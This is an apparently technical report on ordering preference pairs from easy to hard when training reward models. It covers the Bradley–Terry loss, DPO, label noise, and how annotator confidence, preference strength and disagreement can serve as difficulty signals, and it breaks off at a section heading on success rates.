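# Easy-to-hard curricula for reward-model training: measuring difficulty, and whether human or model signals work better

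## Reward models, preference pairs and what a curriculum is

A reward model scores answers to predict which ones people, or a trusted judge, would prefer. Developers of language models rely on these scores because they cannot write down in advance what makes a summary faithful or an explanation clear, but a person comparing two summaries can usually pick the better one. The reward model learns from many such choices and can then score answers that nobody has reviewed. Curriculum learning, an older idea borrowed from human teaching, means training a model on easy examples first and harder ones later. One question for reward models is whether easy-first training makes them judge better, especially on hard coding, reasoning and mathematics. Another is how to decide which examples are easy, and whether people or models rank them more usefully.

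### Where preference pairs come from

Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two answers, one marked as preferred. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI researchers sampled summaries of Reddit posts from several sources, including the model they were training, and sent them in pairs to human evaluators, who chose the better one. They trained a reward model on those choices, then trained the summarising model to increase the reward model's scores. They could then repeat the process with the improved summariser.

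Annotators often record how strongly they prefer one answer over another. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a five-point scale that runs from a strong preference for one answer, through a tie, to a strong preference for the other, and an eight-point scale that doesn't allow ties. Most developers then discard the strength of the preference and keep only the winner. Llama 2's training loss required a strongly preferred answer to win by a wider margin, but Meta dropped this term in Llama 3 after the gains shrank. The strength ratings are still useful for designing a curriculum, because pairs with a strong preference are natural candidates for the easy end.

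Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, while one by a strong language model costs less than a cent. Many developers therefore use a language model as the judge, giving it the question, both answers and instructions on how to judge, and recording its verdict. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, the judge picks the answer that better fits a principle from a written list. As a rule of thumb, Lambert says human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels are consistent but more biased, so a judge's biases recur across the whole dataset. In mathematics and code, developers can often use a program instead of a judge to check the answers, then pair a correct one with an incorrect one.

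In all other cases the label is relative, so the preferred answer only has to be better than the other one, and both may be wrong. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats such labels as judgements made under instructions and time pressure. It cautions that an annotator may reward confidence in a wrong answer and that two reasonable annotators may disagree. Label noise is the share of pairs with a wrong preference label. The term is less precise than it sounds, because on a close pair there may be no fact about which label is right.

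### From comparisons to scores

Nearly all reward models of this kind rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcomes of paired comparisons. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $y^+$ for the preferred answer and $y^-$ for the rejected one. The reward gap is the difference between their scores, $\Delta = r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)$, and the probability that a judge prefers $y^+$ is

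$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y^+)}}{e^{r(x,y^+)} + e^{r(x,y^-)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}} = \sigma(\Delta).$$

Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average of

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(\Delta)$$

over all pairs. The derivative of this loss with respect to the gap has size $1-\sigma(\Delta)$, and it sets how strongly a pair pushes the two scores apart.

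| Reward gap | Probability of the recorded choice | Loss | Size of the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 0.2 | 55% | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| −2 | 12% | 2.13 | 0.88 |

At a gap of 2, the model is 88% confident in the recorded choice and the loss is small. At 0.2, it is close to guessing, and the pair pushes almost four times as hard. In the last row, the model scores the rejected answer well above the preferred one. Either the model is wrong and can learn from the pair, or the label is wrong and the strongest push in the table goes in the wrong direction, but the loss is the same in both cases.

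The formula depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt changes nothing. A raw score of 5 on one prompt therefore does not necessarily mean a better answer than a 3 on another, but the gaps within the two pairs can be compared. Papers on curricula rank pairs by this gap, also called the margin or reward distance, and treat pairs with a large gap as easy.

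In practice, a developer starts from a language model and adds a small output layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of the answer into a single number. Developers usually train on the pairs only once, to avoid overfitting, but Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found in *RewardBench 2* that eight of their eighteen best reward models had gone through the data twice. With one pass, each pair is used to update the model only once, and the order of the pairs determines when.

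### How the scores steer another model

The simplest use of a finished reward model is best-of-N sampling: a language model writes N answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Developers also filter training data by score. The most influential use is reinforcement learning, in which the answering model, called the policy, writes answers, receives their scores and changes so as to score higher. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), and the usual objective is

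$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy before this stage of training, the KL term measures how far the new policy has moved from it, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate reward model. The best policy under the objective has a known form: $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ multiplied by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

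$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on } x.$$

The last term is the same for both answers in a pair, so it cancels out of the gap. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) puts what remains into the Bradley–Terry loss and trains the policy on the pairs directly. The first term is the policy's implicit reward, which is high for an answer that training has made more probable than it was at the start. Every pair in a DPO run therefore has a reward gap, so researchers can rank and order pairs as they would for a reward model. Much of the evidence on ordering preference pairs comes from DPO. These experiments mostly measure the quality of the policy's answers, so they give only indirect evidence on whether ordering the pairs would improve a separate reward model.

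### Outcome and process reward models

For mathematics and other reasoning tasks, researchers also train reward models on single solutions. An outcome reward model estimates whether a solution ends in the correct answer. It learns from solutions marked right or wrong by their final answer, so a solution with a false step still counts as right if its answer is correct. A process reward model scores each step and is trained on a label for every step. People supply these labels, or researchers estimate them by having a model continue from a given step many times and counting how often it reaches the right answer. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) trains a hybrid model on both kinds of label.

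Lambert points to a common confusion here. A developer who trains with the Bradley–Terry loss on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions has built an ordinary preference reward model, whatever the subject matter. The distinction matters for curricula because a single labelled solution has no second answer to compare it with, and so no reward gap. A curriculum for an outcome or process model therefore needs some other measure of difficulty.

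### Hard tasks and hard comparisons

Task difficulty is how hard a prompt is to answer well, and comparison difficulty is how hard it is to tell which of two answers is better. Either can be high while the other is low. Suppose a prompt asks for the proof of a deep theorem about prime numbers, and one answer is a complete proof while the other begins by stating that every prime is odd. Few people could write the proof, but anyone who remembers that 2 is a prime can reject the other answer. A prompt asking why 7 times 8 is 56 is very easy to answer, but choosing between two correct explanations may be close to tossing a coin.

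Studies differ in whether they use task difficulty or comparison difficulty. Sun and colleagues used task difficulty, as graded from level 1 to level 5 in MATH, a set of competition problems. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum-RLAIF*, used comparison difficulty, ranking pairs by reward gap. In one of their examples, a user's neighbour plays loud music all night. A sympathetic reply and an abusive one make an easy pair, while two polite replies make a hard one.

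A reward model for hard mathematics must handle both hard prompts and answers that are hard to tell apart, since it has to distinguish a sound proof from one with a subtle gap. Hard prompts paired with obviously bad rejected answers do not train it to do this. According to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a model trained on data in which every rejected answer is obviously bad may learn coarse preferences about refusals or format but not subtle truthfulness.

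### Ordering, pruning and training on easy tasks alone

A curriculum needs a difficulty signal, which is a number or label that ranks the data from easy to hard, and a schedule, which uses that ranking to set the order of training. *A Survey on Curriculum Learning* (2020) calls these the "difficulty measurer" and the "training scheduler". In the standard form of the method, the schedule ends with the model training on the whole dataset. Two other practices that are often called curricula do not end this way.

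Ordering keeps all the data and changes only when the model trains on each example. Lin and colleagues used a staged curriculum, in which they split the prompts into four equal blocks and trained on the blocks from easiest to hardest. The resulting reward models were more accurate than those trained without stages.

*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines pruning, which leaves out the hardest data, with a curriculum. The team trained DPO models on half of a preference dataset, measured the models' loss on the other half, and treated high-loss pairs as difficult. On UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, their method discards the harder half of the pairs and sorts the rest from easy to hard. Its overall gain over ordinary DPO therefore mixes the effects of pruning and ordering, so the team also trained on a shuffled version of the easy half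 to separate them.

Training on easy tasks alone differs from pruning because the hard examples are missing for lack of anyone able to label them, whereas a developer who prunes has the labels and chooses not to use them. Sun and colleagues assumed that people can supply reliable solutions for easy problems but none for hard ones. They trained reward models on MATH levels 1 to 3 and used them to score solutions to problems at levels 4 and 5. Their goal was easy-to-hard generalisation, which means good performance on hard tasks after training only on easy ones.

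Toborek, Seiffarth and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Curriculum Learning in NLP*, surveyed 107 curriculum strategies from 90 papers on language processing. They found that many also filter for data quality or subject area, so results reported as curriculum learning may come from methods that cannot be compared. A clean test of ordering uses the same set of pairs in every run and changes only their order, with a shuffled run as the control.

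### What counts as a better reward model

Researchers test reward models directly by measuring accuracy on held-out pairs, which is the share of pairs outside the training data in which the model gives the preferred answer the higher score. Guessing yields 50%. Malik and colleagues made the test harder in RewardBench 2 by comparing one good answer with three bad ones for most prompts, which lowers the guessing rate on those prompts to 25%.

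The indirect test is to train a policy against the reward model and measure the policy's win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers its answer to a reference model's. Lin and colleagues used 1,000 prompts, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge and the base model as the reference model.

The two tests agree well for some uses and poorly for others. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between the RewardBench 2 score and the quality of the answers the models picked out of sixteen (best-of-N). The link was weak with PPO. Policies trained against reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 performed about equally well, and results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different model families. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests agreement with individual users' preferences, reports rank correlations of only 0.26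 with best-of-N results and 0.37 with PPO results.

A policy can also have a high win rate when its reward model is poor. In one of Lin and colleagues' comparison runs, which used no curriculum, a small reward model trained on Constitutional AI labels agreed with human choices about harmlessness on 55% of pairs, barely better than guessing. The policy trained against it still beat the base model 79% of the time. The base model is a weak opponent, so a policy may beat it even if the reward model gets only the broad direction right. Accuracy on hard held-out pairs is more direct evidence of how well a reward model judges hard comparisons.

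## Reasons to expect easy-first training to help, and reasons to doubt it

The three main arguments for showing a reward model easy pairs first are that they may steer training towards a better solution, that their labels contain fewer mistakes, and that people can judge them when they could not judge harder ones. Only the first argument depends on order. The other two are reasons to prefer easy pairs at any point in training, so they support removing hard pairs at least as much as delaying them.

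### Easy examples as a smoother path

*Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Narvekar, Peng and colleagues, 2020) traces curricula for machines to the early 1990s, when researchers tried them on grammar learning and robot control. *Curriculum Learning* (Bengio, Louradour and colleagues, 2009) named the method and proposed that it might help by acting as a continuation method. Training a neural network moves its parameters downhill on a loss surface with many valleys, and a bad start can leave them in a poor one. A continuation method starts on a smoothed version of the surface, which shows only its broad shape, and gradually removes the smoothing.

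Bengio and colleagues proposed that easy examples do this smoothing. In their definition, a number $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1 during training, and the model trains on the distribution

$$Q_\lambda(z) \propto W_\lambda(z)\,P(z),$$

where $P$ is the full dataset and $W_\lambda(z)$ is the weight of example $z$. Weights may only rise, the data must become more varied, and every weight must equal 1 at the end. Easy examples therefore stay in the mix throughout. A staged curriculum that drops each block when it moves to the next does not meet this definition, so the theory doesn't directly cover it.

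In one experiment in "Curriculum Learning" (Bengio et al., 2009), a small network learned to classify images of rectangles, ellipses and triangles. It did best when the first half of its 256 training passes used only squares, circles and equilateral triangles. A network trained on both sets mixed together did significantly worse, so the extra images alone do not explain the gain. Another experiment was closer to reward modelling, because the network had to score a genuine five-word passage at least 1 higher than a copy with a random last word. Training began with the 5,000 most common words and added 5,000 more on each pass through Wikipedia. The curriculum lowered the average log rank of the correct word from 2.83 to 2.78, a small but statistically significant improvement.

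In these tests the researchers decided what was easy. Kumar, Packer and Koller (2010), in *Self-Paced Learning for Latent Variable Models*, objected that what looks easy to a person may not be easy for the learner, and let the learner's own loss decide. Their method minimises

$$r(w) + \sum_i v_i f_i(w) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_i v_i,$$

where $w$ is the model's parameters, $r(w)$ a penalty on complexity, $f_i(w)$ the loss on example $i$, and $v_i$ a switch that is 1 if the example counts and 0 if not. The best setting of the switch includes an example exactly when its loss is below $1/K$. Lowering $K$ step by step lets in harder examples until all of them count. With the Bradley–Terry loss, the rule $-\log\sigma(\Delta) < 1/K$ is a cut-off on the reward gap. Setting $1/K = 0.69$, for instance, admits every pair that the model already ranks correctly. Ordering pairs by the learner's own reward gap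 is thus close to self-paced learning.

Kumar and colleagues found that self-paced training helped mostly where standard training settled in a bad optimum. In a task of classifying DNA sequences for five proteins, it cut the test error from 35.4% to 30.8% on one protein where this happened. On the other four, the two methods differed by less than a percentage point.

Reward models are less likely to get stuck in this way, since they start from pretrained language models. In *Curriculum Learning as Transport*, Shin and Alvarez-Melis (2026) tested how much the starting point matters. When they trained mostly small models from scratch on 12 synthetic tasks, easy-first order beat its exact reverse on the hardest level in 92 of 99 conditions. It also beat a control with the same mix of difficulty levels in random order. When they fine-tuned three pretrained language models to answer science and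 reasoning questions, uniform random sampling had or tied for the highest average accuracy at every training length, though usually by a point or less.

Difficulty labels were noisier in that second test, so Shin and Alvarez-Melis also varied the amount of pretraining on the synthetic tasks. With more pretraining, easy-first training's lead over reverse order fell from 13.5 points to 2.3, and its lead over the matched random control fell from 3.9 to 0.2. *Tilting the Odds at the Lottery* (2024) similarly reports that networks much larger than their task requires gain less from curricula.

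A theorem in *Towards Eliminating Catastrophic Forgetting in the Curriculum Learning of Math Reasoning Tasks* (2026) suggests a reason. One of its conditions for an easy stage to save training steps is

$$\lVert\theta_e^* - \theta^*\rVert \le \lVert\theta_0 - \theta^*\rVert - \varepsilon_e,$$

where $\theta_0$ is the starting point, $\theta^*$ the solution to the full problem, $\theta_e^*$ the solution to the easy problem and $\varepsilon_e$ the error that remains after the easy stage. The easy solution must lie closer to the goal than the starting point does. Pretraining moves the starting point closer to the goal, which makes the condition harder to meet. None of these results comes from a reward model, and learning to compare answers may be newer to a pretrained model than learning to produce them.

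### Close pairs and wrong labels

The noise argument rests on a short calculation. Suppose a share $p$ of people prefer answer A to answer B. If the reward model gives A a lead of $\Delta$, its average loss over those people's choices is

$$L(\Delta) = -p\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta), \qquad \frac{dL}{d\Delta} = \sigma(\Delta) - p.$$

The loss is lowest where $\sigma(\Delta) = p$, so the ideal gap is $\Delta^* = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. A gap of 0 is equivalent to guessing and always gives a loss of 0.693.

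| Share preferring A | Ideal gap | Loss at the ideal gap | Saving over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.688 | 0.005 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.562 | 0.131 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 0.199 | 0.495 |

At 55% agreement, even a perfect reward model has almost the same loss as guessing, but an overconfident one can do much worse. Most datasets hold one label per pair, and the loss on that label keeps falling as the reward gap grows, so nothing in the pair itself keeps the gap from growing past 0.2, the value that matches 55% agreement. If a large model fits a label that agrees with the majority and reaches a gap of 2, its average loss on other people's choices is 1.03, compared with 0.69 for guessing. Fitting one of the 45% of labels that go against the majority gives an even higher loss.

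Real preference data shows the same pattern. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) trained ten reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, each in a different random order, and averaged their reward gaps for each pair. GPT-4 then relabeled the validation pairs. Its labels matched the originals on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the largest gaps, 54.4% of pairs with gaps near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest, mostly negative, gaps.

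How strongly people say they prefer an answer seems to carry similar information. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their choices after three days. They picked the same answer in 34 of 46 cases where they had first called it much better, but in only 17 of 29 where they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but the difference is in the direction expected from the calculation.

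Ranking pairs by gap or loss puts both near-ties and pairs whose strongly negative gap suggests a wrong label at the hard end. *RLTHF* (2025) describes wrong labels in human preference data as mixed in with the pairs that are hard to annotate. The same problem occurs in image data. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that about 36% of the images in ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of difficult pictures, have a wrong label.

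Noisy pairs may be better corrected or removed than saved for last. Wang and colleagues split their training data into ten equal parts by gap and trained a separate reward model on each. Models trained on the two lowest parts did worse than chance, and those trained on the next two did about as well as chance. Flipping the labels in the two lowest parts made them useful. A staged curriculum would train on these pairs last, with no later training to repair the damage. *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks* (2021) even suggests a reason to reverse the order, since when hard data is very noisy, a model may make better use of the clean data if it comes last.

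### Labels that people can supply

The oversight argument concerns task difficulty. People can check a solution to a school problem, but on a research question they may not be able to reliably tell a good answer from one that is merely plausible. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) makes this point about research tasks that have no clear test of success. Breaking such a task into smaller ones helps, but human experts are likely to still disagree about some of the parts.

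If hard examples are both more expensive to label and more often mislabelled, easy ones may be better value. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) tested this with university-level science questions. It assumed, but did not measure, that hard questions are mislabelled twice as often as easy ones. Once the error rates reached 10% for easy data and 20% for hard, training on the easy data gave better accuracy on the hard test. The experiment trained a simple classifier on a language model's internal state to answer questions, so it did not test reward modelling.

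The argument is weaker for much of mathematics and code, where a program can check the final answer or run the tests however hard the problem is. It is stronger for proofs, code quality and anything else a program cannot check. Even there, it justifies training only on easy tasks, and does not help decide when in training to use hard labels that are already available and trusted.

### What easy pairs fail to teach

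A pair's push on the scores fades as its reward gap grows, so pairs the model has already learned change it little. At a gap of 4 the push is 0.018, compared with 0.5 for a pair the model cannot yet tell apart, so about 28 learned pairs push as hard as one new one. This is a reason to move on from easy pairs once the model has learned them. It doesn't count against starting with them, because a new reward model has learned none of them and they push as hard as any others. Bengio and colleagues similarly suggested in 2009 that a learner should concentrate on examples near the frontier of its ability, neither too easy nor too difficult. The stronger claim that some pairs exceed a model's capacity is an argument for pruning.

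A model may also learn surface patterns from easy pairs instead of the intended preference. In one of Wang and colleagues' strongest pairs, with an average gap of 9.16, a user asks for a singer's home address. The preferred answer refuses and the rejected one supplies an address. A model could get this pair right by learning about privacy, or by learning that answers beginning with "No" are preferred. When Wang and colleagues trained only on the tenth of the data with the largest gaps, the training loss fell quickly towards zero while the validation loss rose, which they attributed to surface patterns. Softening the labels, so that the model could not drive its loss to zero, improved the result considerably. That tenth still produced a good reward model, though not the best of the ten parts.

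### What later stages erase

Ding and Ye (2026), in *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics*, worked out when training on one difficulty level harms another. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss on level $i$. One small training step on level $j$, with learning rate $\eta$, changes the loss on level $i$ by about $-\eta\, g_i^{T} g_j$. If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, both levels improve, and if they oppose each other, progress on one costs the other. To compare levels, Ding and Ye divide by the effect of training on level $i$ directly:

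$$\mathrm{Re}(i,j) = \frac{g_i^{T} g_j}{g_i^{T} g_i}.$$

A value of 1 means that a step on level $j$ helps level $i$ as much as a step on level $i$ itself would.

One study fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve problems under three schedules with the same budget: a pure easy-to-hard curriculum, the same curriculum with half of each stage replaced by randomly drawn examples, and a random order throughout.

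| Task | Curriculum | Half random | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 20.5% | 19.0% | 16.4% |
| Maths (iGSM) | 35.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% |
| Code (KodCode) | 58.0% | 58.2% | 60.7% |

On Sudoku, moving on to harder puzzles without reviewing easier ones worked better, because training on the hardest puzzles also kept lowering the loss on the easier ones. That transfer was much weaker in maths and code, where reviewing earlier levels worked better.

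Reward models add a complication. For two preference pairs $a$ and $b$, the product of gradients is

$$g_a^{T} g_b = (1-\sigma(\Delta_a))(1-\sigma(\Delta_b))\,\nabla\Delta_a^{T}\nabla\Delta_b.$$

If longer answers are preferred in the easy block and rejected in the hard one, the last factor is likely to be negative, and training on the hard block will then undo what the model learned from the easy block. Easy pairs with a large gap have some protection because their factor $1-\sigma(\Delta_a)$ is close to zero. Pairs learned by only a narrow margin are more at risk of being forgotten.

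### Random and hard-first orders

Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020) ran the largest early comparison of training orders in *When Do Curricula Work?*, training more than 25,000 image classifiers. They ranked images by how consistently networks classified them correctly without having trained on them. They then built up the training set from the easiest images, from the hardest, or in random order, using up to 180 schedules, and compared the results with ordinary training on the whole shuffled set.

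At the standard length of 100 passes through the data, none of the three orders (easy-first, hard-first and random) reliably beat ordinary training. Some schedules looked better, but the advantage disappeared when Wu and colleagues compared them with the best of an equally large number of ordinary runs. When they cut training to five passes or one, easy-first beat ordinary training but hard-first did not. At one pass, random order also helped, so part of the gain came from starting with a small dataset.

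Easy-first training also won by a wide margin when 20% to 80% of the labels were scrambled. At 20% and 60% noise, though, the best schedules never reached the noisy images, so in this report's terms they were pruning the data.

Reward models usually train for one pass on noisy labels, conditions in which curricula seem likely to help. But Wu and colleagues' short runs could repeat easy images and leave others out. When a reward model trains on every pair exactly once, a curriculum can change only the order of the pairs.

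In theory, too, the best order can vary. For data that is half easy and half hard, *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning* (2025) finds settings in which the best order is easy, then hard, then easy again. When the learning rate is tuned as well, easy-first is optimal in every setting considered, with the rate dropping sharply at the switch to hard examples. Comparing orders at one fixed learning rate may therefore put easy-first at a disadvantage. For language models that solve maths problems, *What Makes a Good Curriculum?* (2025) reports that whether easy-first or hard-first works better depends on the model's ability, the complexity of the task and the difficulty signal.

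### How to tell the arguments apart

A gain in overall accuracy fits several of these arguments. More specific results can separate them.

| Argument | What experiments should show if it holds |
|---|---|
| Smoother optimisation | Easy-first beats a shuffled run on identical pairs, most clearly in short runs and with little pretraining |
| Label noise | Removing or correcting low-gap pairs works at least as well as placing them last, and gains grow with the error rate |
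| Oversight | A reward model trained on easy tasks alone scores hard answers well, and has the greatest advantage where hard labels are poor |
| Learned pairs teach little | Long easy stages waste training, and difficulty ranks updated from the learner's current gaps beat fixed ones |
| Shallow cues | After the easy stage, accuracy is poor on pairs whose answers match in length and tone |
| Forgetting | Accuracy on easy pairs falls during later stages, and mixing some of them back in restores it |

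Coding and maths pairs are especially useful for testing whether label noise explains the gain from easy-first training, because a program can check most of their labels. If easy-first order still beats shuffled order on pairs with verified labels, noise cannot be the explanation. If the gain disappears once the labels are clean, the curriculum was probably helping by filtering out mislabelled pairs.

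## Difficulty signals from people and from labels on the data

Each of these tests needs data ranked from easy to hard, and people can supply the ranking in several ways. Annotators can report how sure they are of a choice or how much better the preferred response is. Several annotators can also label the same pair, which shows where they disagree. These signals measure comparison difficulty. The share of people who solve a problem measures task difficulty.

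### How sure the annotator is

In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, annotators first wrote down what they took each summary in a pair to mean, without seeing the post. They then compared the two summaries on a 9-point scale that recorded how confident they were that one was better. Pairs can be ranked from easy to hard by how far their ratings are from the middle of the scale, with 1 or 9 marking an easy pair and 5 a hard one.

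Asking for confidence adds almost no work, since the annotator has already read both summaries, but people use confidence scales differently. OpenAI's researchers labelled some pairs themselves and worked out, for each annotator, the confidence level above which they expected 80% agreement with their own choices. Without such a correction, a curriculum sorted by raw confidence would partly reflect how each annotator uses the scale, with bold annotators' pairs placed early and cautious annotators' pairs placed late.

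The researchers applied these thresholds to clean the validation set they used to choose between reward models. They also tried removing low-confidence labels from the training data, but this made the reward models less accurate, even though those labels were less useful than confident ones. Leaving out annotators who agreed less often with the researchers didn't help either. On this dataset, pairs that people found hard were still useful for training, which favours placing them late over discarding them. The researchers did not report a test of that order, but they did find that the order of the data affected the result, as did the random starting weights of the output layer. They trained 3 to 10 versions of each reward model and kept the best, so a single curriculum run that beats a single shuffled run may have done so by chance.

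The source of the answers is another clue to difficulty, and using it requires no extra labeling. Agreement between annotators and researchers ranged from about 65% to about 85%. It was lowest when the weakest annotators compared two summaries from one policy trained by reinforcement learning, and highest when the best annotators compared a model's summary with one written by a person. The appendix also gives agreement on pairs in which one model wrote both summaries.

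| Model that wrote both summaries | Two annotators agree | Reward model agrees with an annotator |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters, supervised training | 68.6% | 70.8% |
| 6.7 billion parameters, supervised training | 70.8% | 69.7% |
| 6.7 billion parameters, trained on human feedback | 60.4% | 62.3% |

The 60.4% figure has a standard error of almost six percentage points, so the drop is only suggestive. If it is real, comparisons become harder as the policy improves, and a developer who collects new pairs in rounds will get harder pairs each round without planning a curriculum.

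One hard pair consists of two summaries of a Reddit post by someone anxious about shopping for a wedding dress without a mother. The first summary covers most of the post but wrongly states that the user doubts whether to try on dresses at all. The second is accurate but leaves out most of the story. Four annotators chose the first and three the second. They disagreed about whether accuracy or coverage matters more, so more careful labeling would not settle this pair.

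### How much better the winner is

Rating how much better one answer is than another is different from rating confidence in one's own choice. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta asked annotators to grade each preferred answer as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (which also covered "unsure"). These grades already rank the pairs by preference strength, and they also predicted how well Meta's two reward models did on new pairs.

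| Grade from the annotator | Helpfulness model on helpfulness pairs | Safety model on safety pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |

Annotators also agreed with each other more often on the clearer pairs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports a similar four-grade scale for the next generation of models. Meta pruned this data by preference strength, training its reward models and DPO models only on pairs in the top two grades.

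In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected grades from 3 to 5 annotators for each pair of answers. The scale ran from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero and a separate option for pairs in which neither answer was valid. They averaged the three grades closest to one another and rounded the result. They dropped the 10% of pairs where those three grades spanned more than two points, such as −1, 2 and 3, and the 22% whose average rounded to zero, such as −1, −1 and 1. That left 7,118 pairs.

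The grades were much less consistent before this cleaning. Weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.489 on the raw grades, 0.843 after the first filter and 0.878 after the second. The weighting penalised a disagreement between −3 and 3 far more than one between −1 and 1. Much of the rise is automatic, because the filters remove the pairs on which people disagreed. They also remove the hardest pairs, so a curriculum built on the cleaned data has no truly hard final stage.

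The team then tested whether strength helps in training a reward model. In one version of the loss, the strength $m$ of 1, 2 or 3 multiplies the ordinary Bradley–Terry term:

$$\mathcal{L} = -m \log \sigma(\Delta).$$

A pair of strength 3 thus counts as much as three pairs of strength 1. This weighting emphasises easy pairs throughout training and involves no ordering. On RewardBench, a benchmark of held-out preference pairs, the weighted loss scored 92.7 against 91.5 for the ordinary one. On the benchmark's maths and code pairs, the weighted loss scored lower, 96.0 against 97.9. When training started from a model already trained to predict helpfulness ratings, the weighted loss scored higher on these pairs too, 96.7 against 95.4. These gaps are small and change sign, so they give little guidance for hard coding and maths.

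Preference strength is easy to record, but judging it on technical subjects takes expert annotators. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used over 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions to build a dataset of 40,476 pairs. Science annotators needed a relevant degree, and code annotators needed software engineering experience. With at least three annotators per pair, the dataset required more than 121,000 judgements. At one dollar each, the low end of Lambert's estimate, these would cost over $120,000, and specialists usually charge more.

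The same grade can also mean different things in different parts of a dataset. In HelpSteer3, grades cluster around −2 and 2 in the general, science and code parts, but around 0 in the multilingual part. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest two explanations. Scale AI, which supplied the annotators for the first three parts, may have trained them, deliberately or not, to give strong judgements, while the multilingual annotators came from another company and hedged more often. Or the multilingual prompts may have been easier, so that the answers differed less. The choice of company doesn't fully explain the difference, because Scale AI also supplied the annotators for the older HelpSteer2 data, where grades cluster around 0. Sorting the whole dataset by strength of preference would push many multilingual pairs into the last stage. A developer can avoid this by ranking pairs within each part and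 then merging the ranks.

A weak preference can itself have two causes. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, extend the Bradley–Terry model with a noise scale $q(x)$ for each prompt:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{q(x)}\right).$$

A reward gap of 1 with $q=1$ and a gap of 2 with $q=2$ both give 73%. In the first case the answers are close. In the second they differ more, but the prompt is so unclear that people's choices vary. Choices alone cannot distinguish the two cases, and preference data usually has only one pair per prompt, which is not enough to estimate $q$ for that prompt. Khorasani and colleagues therefore fitted one small network that predicts $q$ from features of the prompt. With a reward model as judge, their DPO models with the fitted $q$ won 57.7% of comparisons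 against a control with a constant $q$. They caution that the fitted $q$ may reflect errors in the auxiliary models used to estimate it as well as real uncertainty among annotators.

The method also assumes that annotators treat the steps from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3 as equal. A staged curriculum doesn't need this assumption because it uses only the order of the grades.

### When annotators disagree

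Disagreement needs no special question. Several people label the same item, and the split of their votes becomes a number, usually the entropy

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the share of annotators who chose label $k$. If four annotators agree, $H$ is 0. A split of three to one gives 0.81 and an even split gives 1. Low entropy marks the easy end of the ranking.

Agreement among a handful of annotators is a crude signal of difficulty. Three people choosing between two answers can only agree or split two to one, so every pair falls into one of two groups, and much of the sorting is due to chance. If 55% of all people prefer one answer, the pair is nearly a toss-up, yet three random annotators will be unanimous 26% of the time. If 95% prefer it, they will be unanimous 86% of the time. An "easy" stage made of unanimous pairs would therefore contain a fair number of near-ties.

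Better estimates require more labels per pair, so a developer with a fixed budget can label fewer pairs. In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, annotators agreed with each other 72% of the time, and taking the majority vote of three raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The team still collected only one label for most pairs so that it could label more of them.

Annotator disagreement also fails to identify hard pairs on which everyone makes the same mistake. Annotators may all prefer a fluent proof with a hidden gap, and their unanimous vote would put the pair in the first stage of the curriculum. This is a risk in advanced subjects. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* cites evidence that people who have or are pursuing a physics PhD get up to 40% of sufficiently specialised physics problems wrong, even though the problems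 have objective answers.

### Success rates and item response theory
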